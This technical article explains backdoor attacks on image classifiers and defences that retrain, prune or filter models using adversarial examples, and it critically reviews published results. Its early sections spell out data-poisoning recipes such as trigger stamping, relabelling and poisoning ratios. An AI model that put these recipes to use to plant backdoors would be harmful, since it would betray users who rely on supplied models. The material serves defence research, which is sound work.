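# How adversarial examples are used to remove backdoors from trained neural networks

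## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the defender's task

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The backdoored model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly, using a search on a trained model, so that the model misclassifies them. They exist even for models that nobody has tampered with, because ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to them.

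Some defences use adversarial examples to remove backdoors. The defender searches a suspect model for adversarial examples, expecting the search to find the backdoor, and then uses the results to retrain, prune or filter the model. Most of this research concerns image classifiers.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Training a large network is expensive, so many users hand the job to a cloud provider or download a network that somebody else has trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed what a dishonest supplier could do with that trust. Their recipe is short. Pick a small random share of the training images, stamp the trigger on a copy of each, relabel the copies with the target label, and train on the mixture as usual. The training objective is still the standard one,

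$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is small when the network gives the label $y_i$ a high probability. The only difference is that some of the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are now triggered images with false labels. Nothing in a picture of a dog explains the label "plane", so the easiest way for the network to fit such pictures is to tie the white square in their corner to "plane".

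Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier, using one bright corner pixel as the trigger. The network gave more than 99.9% of triggered digits the attacker's label, but its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tested it on held-out clean images would see nothing wrong. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

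Experiments often poison 10% of the training data, but an attacker can succeed with far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added only about 50 poisoned pictures to some 600,000 clean ones, and the face recogniser trained on them gave the target label to more than 90% of faces with the trigger.

In an all-to-one attack, the network assigns every triggered input the same target label, whatever its true class. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the true class and is usually the next class, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. Most published tests use the all-to-one form.

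The attacks that recur in tests of these defences differ mainly in the trigger:

- BadNets puts a fixed patch, such as a small white square, in one place on the image.
- Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. Chen and colleagues set each pixel to $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the image, $k$ is the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon in one version) and $\alpha$ is small.
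- SIG adds faint sinusoidal stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, put them only on images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed true.
- Narcissus is another attack that leaves the labels unchanged.
- Refool overlays a reflection of the kind a window leaves in a photograph. In the original version, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, the labels again stay true.
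- LF adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, designed it after they found that the usual triggers leave high-frequency traces which a simple detector can pick up.
- WaNet bends the image very slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use one smooth warp for all images, and they also train on randomly warped images with true labels, so that the network reacts to their warp and no other.
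- Input-Aware uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the pair so that one image's trigger does nothing on another image.
- SSBA, which some papers abbreviate as ISSBA, hides a short text string in the image as invisible noise. The noise comes from an encoder network, and Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, chose the method because it gives every image different noise.

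Attacks that leave the labels unchanged are harder to carry out. The content of a correctly labelled image already predicts its label, so the network is less likely to learn the trigger than when the label is false and only the trigger predicts it. Barni and colleagues therefore had to mark between 20% and 40% of the target class on handwritten digits, and success fell quickly below 20%. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs, has ten classes of equal size, so a SIG attack that poisons 10% of the dataset has to mark every training image of the target class.

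Triggers also differ in whether they stay the same from image to image, which matters to a defender. Li and colleagues argued that the main defences of their day all depended on a constant trigger, because a defender can reconstruct a pattern that has the same effect on every image. Input-Aware and SSBA vary the trigger from image to image. WaNet falls in between, because it applies the same warp to every image but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image.

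### Finding adversarial examples

An untargeted adversarial example only has to receive some wrong class. A targeted one has to receive a particular wrong class. For the untargeted kind, the search looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss on the true label as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

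Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the second condition keeps all $d$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1). The budget limits the change to any single pixel when $p=\infty$, and the Euclidean length of the change when $p=2$. For a targeted example, the search minimises the loss on the chosen wrong label instead. The choice of norm determines which triggers the search can reproduce. For example, a white square on a dark corner changes each pixel it covers by almost the full range, so it lies far outside a small $\ell_\infty$ budget, however small the square is.

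Projected gradient descent is the usual way to carry out the search. (In this use it climbs the loss, despite the name.) It works as follows:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. This shows in which direction each pixel should move to increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. In the common $\ell_\infty$ version only the sign of the gradient counts.
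4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection. Clip pixel values to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

A two-pixel image classifier illustrates the search. Let the score be $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, with a positive score meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog", and let the probability of "cat" be $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The image $x=(0.6,\,0.3)$ is a cat, with a score of $0.3$, a "cat" probability of $0.574$ and a loss of $-\ln 0.574 = 0.554$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is $(0.574-1)\times(2,-3) = (-0.85,\;1.28)$, so lowering the first pixel and raising the second increases the loss. A step of $0.05$ per pixel gives $(0.55,\,0.35)$. The score falls to $0.05$ and the loss rises to $0.668$, but the classifier still outputs "cat". A second step would reach $(0.50,\,0.40)$, a total change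 of $0.10$ per pixel. If the budget is $0.08$ per pixel, the projection pulls the point back to $(0.52,\,0.38)$. The score there is $-0.10$, so the classifier outputs "dog" and the altered image is an adversarial example.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned this classifier with "dog" as the target label, giving a weight of $-8$ to a third pixel that is black in every clean image. Clean images score the same as before, but the first step of the same search now also raises the third pixel to $0.05$, and the score drops to $-0.35$. The trigger pixel accounts for $0.40$ of the total fall of $0.65$, even though the search uses no information about the backdoor.

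This is the simplest form of the hope behind all of these defences. Deep networks are not linear, so only experiments can show whether their adversarial examples exploit a backdoor in the same way. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial examples for backdoored networks tend to be classified as the backdoor's target label.

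A search can also look for a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the model on many or all images. Such a perturbation is very similar to a trigger. Zeng and colleagues made their LF trigger by running a gradient search on a clean network, smoothing the result at each round, until one pattern pushed images of many classes toward the same label. They then used the pattern to poison a training set. A new network trained on that set gave about 95% of triggered images the target label within one pass through the data, when its accuracy on the training data was still below 30%.

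Adversarial training turns the search into a way of repairing a model. It minimises the loss on the worst example that the search can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of images, projected gradient descent finds the perturbations, and an ordinary training step adjusts the weights so that the perturbed images receive their true labels. This training alone does not protect against backdoors. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding by Weng and colleagues that when a network trains from scratch on poisoned data, making it more robust to adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable to backdoors. The defences covered here start with an already trained model and data that the defender trusts.

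### What the defender has

The typical defender has downloaded a model from a third-party platform such as Hugging Face and wants to make it safe before fine-tuning or deploying it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation, and Wei and colleagues assumed much the same in 2023. The defender has the suspect model, including its weights, and a small clean set of correctly labelled images, often 5% of the size of the training data, which is too little to train a good replacement from scratch. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. The attacker may have controlled only the data, which is enough for BadNets or SSBA, or the entire training process, which WaNet and Input-Aware require.

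Of these assumptions, having a clean set favors the defender most. Mu and colleagues also consider a defender who has no clean set but has the original training data, with the poisoned images mixed in. Their method then has to identify clean images as it runs.

### Measuring a repair

The model after the defence, called the purified model, is evaluated on three metrics. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that still receive the target label. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label.

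A low ASR can be misleading because it counts only the triggered images that are sent to the target label. Suppose a backdoored model sends 970 of 1,000 triggered images to the target label. After a defence, it sends 30 to the target label, 520 to their true class and 450 to other classes. The ASR has fallen from 97% to 3%, and clean accuracy may be unchanged, yet the trigger still causes errors on nearly half of the images. The attacker no longer controls which error occurs, but the errors may still be dangerous, for example if a car misreads a stop sign.

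Some defences have different goals. Mu and colleagues define a purified model as one that gives triggered inputs their true labels. Wei and colleagues aim to reduce backdoor risk, for which they count only triggered inputs classified as the target label, so a model that put every triggered input in some other wrong class would have zero backdoor risk.

Most recent comparisons use a shared benchmark. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code base and ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, across four data sets, four network architectures and poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended, an attack nearly as old, withstood most of them on all four data sets. Success against BadNets alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

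Wu and colleagues also looked at the share of triggered inputs that end up in a third class, neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. This share is 100% minus the sum of ASR and recovery accuracy. It grows with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to the traffic-sign set GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). Their explanation is that more classes make the right one harder to recover. Low clean accuracy must also explain part of the pattern, because a normally trained network of the type they used for this comparison reaches only 58% on clean Tiny ImageNet images, and a repaired network can hardly classify triggered images better than clean ones. But the same type of network reaches 98% on GTSRB and 94% on CIFAR-10, and the share is still larger on GTSRB, so the number of classes probably plays a part.

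A clean network with 94% accuracy on ten classes misclassifies 6% of images, and any given class receives on average about 0.7% of the images from other classes. A purified model with an attack success rate of 1% may be doing no worse than a model that never had a backdoor, so a rate of exactly zero is not the right target.

### Substitutes for the trigger

A defender who had the triggered images could easily repair the network by retraining it on them with their true labels. Retraining on clean images alone is less reliable, and Wu and colleagues offer a likely reason. They fine-tuned networks that had been through a label-consistent attack (one that, like SIG, keeps the true labels), and the backdoor weakened far more when the poisoning ratio was 10% than when it was 5%. At 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so there was little error to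 correct and the weights barely changed. At 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and the weights changed more.

If that is right, the defender needs inputs that the backdoored model misclassifies, and the backdoor must be the cause. Adversarial examples meet the first condition by construction. The defender can make them from the clean set, with their true labels, without knowing the trigger. Researchers disagree about which adversarial examples meet the second condition and can therefore stand in for triggered images.

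Mu and colleagues accept any untargeted example that the search finds on the backdoored model. Another approach looks for one universal perturbation, assuming that a trigger also works on every image. The Input-Aware and SSBA attacks break this assumption. Wei and colleagues keep only shared adversarial examples, which the backdoored model and the model under repair misclassify into the same class. Zhu and colleagues look for perturbations that align with the backdoor's features and leave the main content of the image intact. Other methods use adversarial examples to find the part of the network that carries the backdoor, then suppress that part.

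## Retraining on any adversarial example, correctly labelled

Progressive Backdoor Erasing (Mu and colleagues, released in 2022 and published in 2023) is the least selective of these defences. It retrains the backdoored model on every untargeted adversarial example that the search finds, each with the true label of the image it came from.

### Where untargeted examples land

When Mu and colleagues ran an untargeted search on a clean CIFAR-10 network, the adversarial examples spread about evenly over the wrong classes. They then ran it on CIFAR-10 networks with a WaNet backdoor, using each of the ten classes in turn as the backdoor's target label. In every case, at least 40% of the adversarial examples received the target label, compared with the roughly 10% expected from an even spread.

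The target label was also the most common result for Blended and SIG, for the traffic signs of GTSRB, and for all-to-all attacks, but the size of the effect varies. In their supplementary results, Mu and colleagues report that the target label's share was 29% to 51% for WaNet on ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, depending on which class was the target. For Blended on CIFAR-10, with a picture of a dog as the trigger, the range was only 25% to 32%. The bias is clear in both tests, because no other class received more than 12%. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found the bias with both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and with both projected gradient descent and a second search method, in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers.

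Mu and colleagues suspect that the search finds the backdoor because the backdoor is an easy way to change the output. Planting a backdoor creates neurons that respond to the trigger and push the output towards the target label. A search that follows the gradient will tend to activate those neurons, just as the search on the small cat-and-dog classifier raised the trigger pixel. They support this explanation with a proof for linear classifiers and measurements in which adversarial and triggered images produced similar internal features.

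A defender could also use the label counts to identify the target class, as *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out. Progressive Backdoor Erasing does not need to know the target class, because it treats all adversarial examples alike.

### Two rounds of fine-tuning

With a clean set, the repair has three steps:

1. Run an untargeted search on the backdoored model from every image $x_i$ in the clean set. This gives one altered image $\tilde{x}_i$ for each.
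2. Fine-tune the model on the altered images with their true labels.
3. Fine-tune it again, this time on the unaltered clean images.

Step 2 starts from the backdoored weights and solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the clean set. Unlike in standard adversarial training, the search runs only once, before the fine-tuning starts, so all the examples reflect the weaknesses of the backdoored model. Step 3 is necessary because, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, step 2 lowers accuracy on clean images.

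Mu and colleagues argue that step 2 breaks the link between the trigger and the target label, say "plane". The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so a 5% clean set has 2,500. If the model classifies 40% of the adversarial examples as planes, step 2 includes about 1,000 such pictures, correctly labelled "dog", "ship", "frog" and so on. If the model classifies them as planes because they activate the same neurons as the trigger, activity in those neurons no longer predicts "plane" during step 2, and the network has to use the rest of the picture to reduce its loss. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples would then have much the same effect as fine-tuning on real triggered images with their true labels.

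The label counts alone are not enough to support this argument. An altered image of a dog may be classified as "plane" because it activates the backdoor, or because it now contains faint texture that the network associates with planes. The correct label weakens the backdoor only in the first case. The argument also leaves out the examples that are classified as other classes, which are often the majority.

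### Repairing a model without a clean set

A defender who has only the partly poisoned training data could run the same repair on a random sample of it, but step 3 would then fine-tune the model on triggered images that still have the target label, and so teach it the backdoor again. Mu and colleagues therefore alternate between cleaning the model and cleaning the sample:

1. Draw a random sample from the training data.
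2. Repair the model with this sample, using both rounds of fine-tuning.
3. Run every training image through the original backdoored model and the partly purified one, and compare their outputs.
4. Keep the images on which the two models agree most. They become the new sample for step 2.

To measure agreement, they take the logits, which are the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. If $a'(x)$ is the list of logits from the backdoored model and $a_t(x)$ the list from the model after round $t$, the agreement is the cosine similarity

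$$S(x)=\frac{a'(x)\cdot a_t(x)}{\|a'(x)\|\,\|a_t(x)\|}.$$

For example, suppose a network classifies pictures as plane, dog or cat. For a clean picture of a dog, the backdoored model might give the scores $(1, 8, 2)$ and the purified model $(1, 6, 2)$, so the similarity is $53/53.2$, or nearly 1. With the trigger added, the backdoored model might give $(8, 2, 1)$ and the purified model $(1, 7, 2)$. The similarity drops to $24/61.0$, or about 0.39, so the triggered picture falls to the bottom of the ranking.

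Mu and colleagues keep only the top 10% or 20% of the images in the early rounds, because the model is still poorly purified and the ranking is unreliable. In later rounds they keep up to 70%. They measured the ranking's quality by its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the wanted items come first. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, average precision rose from 0.25 to 0.93.

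This score must measure how well the ranking finds poisoned images. With 10% poisoning, nine images in ten are clean, so even the worst possible ranking would score about 0.74 at finding clean ones. A random ranking would score about 0.10 at finding poisoned ones, so the method started somewhat better than chance and ended close to fully separating poisoned images from clean ones.

In the follow-up paper by Niu and colleagues, this kind of ranking caught 483 of 500 poisoned images for Blended, 473 for SIG and 455 for BadNets. SIG's poisoned images really do belong to the target class, so the purified and backdoored models should give them the same label. The ranking probably still catches them because it compares all the class scores, and the trigger makes the target's score unusually dominant in the backdoored model. BadNets causes more trouble because a handful of triggered images is enough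 to plant it, so the few that the ranking misses can restore part of the backdoor.

A different approach needs no real images at all. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, make a copy of the backdoored model, called the student, and train it against two generator networks. One generator produces artificial images on which the student and the original model disagree most. The other produces small patches that change the student's output as much as possible. With $T$ for the original model, $S$ for the student, $x$ for an artificial image and $p$ for a patch placed at a random position, the student minimises

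$$\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1+\lambda\,\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1 .$$

The first term makes the student imitate the original model, including its accuracy on clean images. Imitation alone would also pass on the backdoor, so the second term penalises large changes in output when a small patch is added. Artificial images have no true labels, so this method requires only that the output stay the same when the patch appears, whereas Mu and colleagues require the correct class.

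Yan and colleagues tested their method on nine backdoored CIFAR-10 models, covering three attacks and three patch sizes. It reduced the mean ASR from 87.31% to 1.59%, while mean clean accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. They also stamped the BadNets trigger on each image nine times to see whether repetition could revive a weakened backdoor. This raised the mean ASR from 2.24% to 60.50% after ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, but only from 0.05% to 1.20% after their own method. These results are strong, but all the triggers were patches of at most five by five pixels, the kind that the second generator produces. The tests do not show that the method would remove a faint overlay such as Blended or a warp such as WaNet. The procedure also takes about six hours on one graphics card.

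### Results and how far to trust them

Mu and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, using ResNet-18 networks. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the clean set, where there was one, was about 5% as large as the training data. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for all-to-one attacks. Each cell shows the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in percent. Adversarial Neuron Pruning is an earlier defence that perturbs a model's weights to find the neurons behind the backdoor, then removes those neurons.

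| Attack | Backdoored model | Fine-tuning on clean images | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Progressive Backdoor Erasing, clean set | Progressive Backdoor Erasing, no clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 / 94.67 | 6.53 / 85.82 | 1.66 / 93.39 | 1.09 / 94.20 | 11.30 / 94.02 |
| Blended | 100.00 / 94.63 | 11.31 / 87.53 | 1.81 / 92.03 | 0.93 / 93.98 | 1.16 / 93.04 |
| SIG | 98.96 / 94.81 | 4.14 / 87.34 | 1.27 / 92.48 | 1.39 / 93.35 | 1.76 / 93.56 |
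| Input-Aware | 99.24 / 94.65 | 8.77 / 94.00 | 1.36 / 93.42 | 1.12 / 93.01 | 1.12 / 93.01 |
| WaNet | 99.50 / 94.15 | 12.80 / 93.42 | 0.62 / 93.36 | 0.46 / 94.32 | 0.86 / 93.67 |

With a clean set, the method removed nearly all of the measured attack success and lowered accuracy by less than two points. It also worked against WaNet and Input-Aware, which defeated Neural Cleanse, a defence that works by reconstructing a fixed trigger. All-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1% or less. The method's lead over Adversarial Neuron Pruning was always less than one point of ASR, and pruning did slightly better against SIG. Differences of this size mean little, since even a clean network has an ASR of about 0.7%.

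The advantage is larger on Tiny ImageNet, at least for WaNet. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an ASR of 16.98%, while Progressive Backdoor Erasing left 5.32% with almost no loss of accuracy. On GTSRB, Progressive Backdoor Erasing brought the ASR below 2% for all five attacks, but it reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 to 4.8 points. Without a clean set, the loss on GTSRB grew to between 7.7 and 9.3 points for every attack except Input-Aware, and BadNets still succeeded on 12.31% of triggered images. Zhu and colleagues describe lost accuracy as a common problem of plain adversarial training and attribute it to unstable optimisation. They also warn that models with a low ASR can still contain backdoor features that an attacker can easily re-activate.

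These figures are all optimistic because Mu and colleagues chose the settings of the adversarial perturbation separately for each backdoor attack. A real defender would not know which attack was used and would have to choose one setting for all of them. The choice is likely to matter, because a small perturbation budget may prevent the search from finding the trigger, and training with a large one may reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

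The Input-Aware results have a separate problem. The figures with and without a clean set are identical to two decimal places, in both accuracy and ASR, on CIFAR-10, on GTSRB and in the all-to-all test. Two runs on different data would almost never match so exactly, so the paper probably reports a single run twice. The follow-up reports a separate CIFAR-10 result without a clean set, with an ASR of 0.57% and an accuracy of 92.33%. The method does seem to work against Input-Aware without clean data, but the original table is not good evidence for this.

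For BadNets without a clean set, the follow-up also reports a much lower ASR than the original paper, 3.41% instead of 11.30%. In this test the defender had only a tenth of the training data, including poisoned images, and could not draw new images from the rest. The lower ASR is not a simple improvement, because clean accuracy was also lower, at 87.91% instead of 94.02%, which means the repaired model made about twice as many errors on clean images.

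Neither paper reports recovery accuracy, so it remains unknown how often the trigger still causes some other error in a repaired model.

### From removing a backdoor to general robustness

Niu and colleagues expanded the method into Progressive Unified Defense, which aims to protect a model against both backdoors and adversarial examples. Their starting point is that the effect of fine-tuning changes as the repair proceeds. On their account, the adversarial examples exploit the backdoor in the early rounds, so training on them weakens it. Once the backdoor is gone, the same search can find only the weaknesses that ordinary networks also have, so the fine-tuning becomes ordinary adversarial training.

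The new method adds three components to the old loop. The first is a second model, the teacher, whose weights $\eta$ are a running average of the weights $\theta$ that successive rounds produce:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\alpha\,\eta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ starts at 0.99, so that the poor early models soon drop out of the average, and is later raised to 0.999. The defender keeps the teacher as the final model. Averaging of this kind was already known to make networks more robust to adversarial examples.

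SPECTRE, an existing filter that looks for statistical outliers in the data, helps to remove poisoned images and complements the comparison of logits. With 500 BadNets images hidden in the data, SPECTRE found 488 and the logit comparison found 455. With 5,000 hidden, SPECTRE found 4,259 and the logit comparison found 4,941. Together they found 499 of the 500 and 4,992 of the 5,000.

The remaining component uses the poisoned images that the filters have found. It raises the model's loss on these images with their false labels, the reverse of ordinary training, and adds a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far. Because the defender now has real triggered images, adversarial examples are no longer needed as substitutes.

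Niu and colleagues also tested each component separately, on a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor. They measured ASR and robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly:

| Version | ASR (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 100.0 | 0.24 |
| Progressive Backdoor Erasing | 1.15 | 50.64 |
| with the averaged teacher | 0.84 | 56.74 |
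| with SPECTRE | 1.02 | 61.13 |
| with reversed training on poisoned images | 0.48 | 50.67 |
| All three (Progressive Unified Defense) | 0.55 | 59.35 |

Reversed training on the poisoned images reduced the ASR most and left robust accuracy unchanged. Averaging and SPECTRE mainly improved robust accuracy. The original method already achieved much of the reduction in ASR and much of the gain in robust accuracy, which it raised from almost nothing to about 51%.

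The full method defended against adversarial examples about as well as standard adversarial training, which is designed for that purpose. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 76.13%, against 77.49% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was about three points higher. Its robust accuracy was lower on GTSRB (68.46% against 70.77%) and slightly higher on ten ImageNet classes (79.89% against 79.18%).

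### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

These results are several years old, and the attacks in them date from 2017 to 2021. Later researchers have re-examined the observation behind the method and reached conflicting results.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, studied the reverse case by starting the search from triggered images. The backdoored model already assigns these to the target label, and the search pushes them away from it. In tests of six attacks on CIFAR-10, the model gave at least 40% of the resulting images their true label. The search also took more steps than from clean images. Yin and colleagues use the number of steps to pick out poisoned training images, which they relabel with the label the search reached before retraining. On average, this flagged 98% of the poisoned images and 1.4%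 of the clean ones. Their findings suggest that a small perturbation can switch a backdoor off, but do not show that a search from a clean image will switch it on, which is what Mu and colleagues need.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports the opposite of the original finding. Untargeted searches by projected gradient descent caused errors in backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several types of trigger, but the networks assigned the adversarial examples to many classes, and the target label was among the least common.

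The two studies use nearly the same dataset and type of network, so these are unlikely to explain the conflict. The perturbation settings are a more plausible cause, particularly if Mu and colleagues adjusted them for each attack when they counted labels, as they did for the repairs. Whatever the cause, a defender cannot assume that an untargeted search will find the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also warns that an even spread of labels does not show that a model is clean.

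The reported repairs still stand, but the new measurement weakens the explanation for them. Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning on clean images, which by itself reduced the ASR to between 4% and 13% on CIFAR-10. Another part may come from general robustness, since a model whose robust accuracy has risen from 0.24% to about 51% reacts much less to small changes of any kind. Such a model may not respond to a faint trigger even if no adversarial example ever activated the backdoor. Repeating the repair with adversarial examples made on a clean network would help to test the explanation. Those examples could not have been aimed at the backdoor, so if they removed it just as well, the bias towards the target label could not be the reason the method works.

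## Searching for one perturbation that works on every input

Progressive Backdoor Erasing makes a separate perturbation for each image, and each one usually fails on other images. Several defences instead search for a universal perturbation, because a single small change that makes the model misclassify all the clean images is probably the trigger or something that acts like it.

### Neural Cleanse

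Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest pattern that sends every image to a given class. They describe a pattern by its colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel. An image $x$ then becomes $x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each class $y_t$ in turn, gradient descent solves

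$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term pushes all the clean images towards $y_t$, and the second keeps the mask small. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

They then check whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest. Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes 50, 55, 60, 65 and 12. The median is 55, the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 43, and the median distance is 5. A class's score is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, and a small pattern that scores above 2 counts as a trigger. Here the last class scores $43/7.4=5.8$. In tests on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points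 out that this method is a search for the smallest adversarial patch and relies on clean models needing much larger patches than backdoored ones.

To repair each model, Wang and colleagues took a clean sample one tenth the size of the training data, stamped the recovered pattern on a fifth of it, kept the true labels and trained for one epoch. They also tried using the real trigger instead of the recovered pattern, and using clean images alone. The table shows the ASR in percent. The first four models have BadNets backdoors. The two Trojan models come from a different attack, which designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons and then retrains the network.

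| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

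On the BadNets models, fine-tuning on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoors, so the recovered trigger must account for their removal, and it worked nearly as well as the real one. This is better evidence that a substitute trigger works than the results for Progressive Backdoor Erasing, where clean fine-tuning alone removed most of the ASR. The Trojan models provide weaker evidence, because clean images removed most or all of those backdoors too.

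A recovered pattern can have the same effect as the trigger without resembling it. For Trojan Square, the recovered mask was less than a tenth the size of the real one and lay elsewhere in the image. When Wang and colleagues pruned the 30% of neurons in one layer that reacted most to the recovered pattern, that pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining on the recovered pattern did remove the backdoor.

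The method is slow when there are many classes. A full search over the 1,283 people in the YouTube set took 5.2 hours. The outlier test also fails when the trigger is large or many classes are backdoored. On GTSRB, it missed square triggers more than 14 pixels wide in 32-pixel-wide images, and it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The search still worked with many backdoored classes, but the test could not reliably identify which patterns were triggers. When all 43 classes were backdoored, retraining on all 43 recovered patterns reduced the mean ASR to 2.83%.

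### One perturbation inside the training objective

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, avoid that decision. Their method, I-BAU, never asks which class the attacker chose. It solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where the $n$ images $x_i$ form the clean set. In standard adversarial training the maximum sits inside the average, so every image gets its own perturbation. Here it sits outside, and one $\delta$ has to raise the loss on all the images together. The search only moves images away from their true labels, so it does not have to run once per class, and it makes no assumption that most classes are free of triggers.

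The usual bound, $C=10$, is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and this bound would allow every one of them to change by 0.18, which anyone could see. Zeng and colleagues tried several bounds on a GTSRB model whose watermark trigger had a norm of 8.7. Bounds above that value removed the backdoor, and even very large ones barely affected accuracy, so they advise defenders to choose a large bound. A defender would then not need to tune the method for each attack, as was done for Progressive Backdoor Erasing, whose results look better because of it. But they tested only one trigger, on the dataset where accuracy is least sensitive to retraining.

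### Why the obvious training loop is unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a universal perturbation and training on it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a BadNets model, using a standard algorithm for universal perturbations. The ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the results differed widely between runs.

They attribute the problem partly to the algorithm, which finds a perturbation for each image and adds them all up. The sum can be less effective than the individual perturbations. If one image is misclassified when a pixel rises by 0.3, and another when the same pixel falls by 0.3, the two changes cancel out and neither image is misclassified.

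Zeng and colleagues also question the usual mathematical justification for alternating, which is Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary weight gradient at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held constant. They object that a search on a deep network will not reach the true maximum, and that the theorem holds only for convex losses. They are wrong about convexity. The full statement in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) requires a compact set of allowed perturbations and a loss with a continuous weight gradient. The simple formula also requires a unique worst perturbation.

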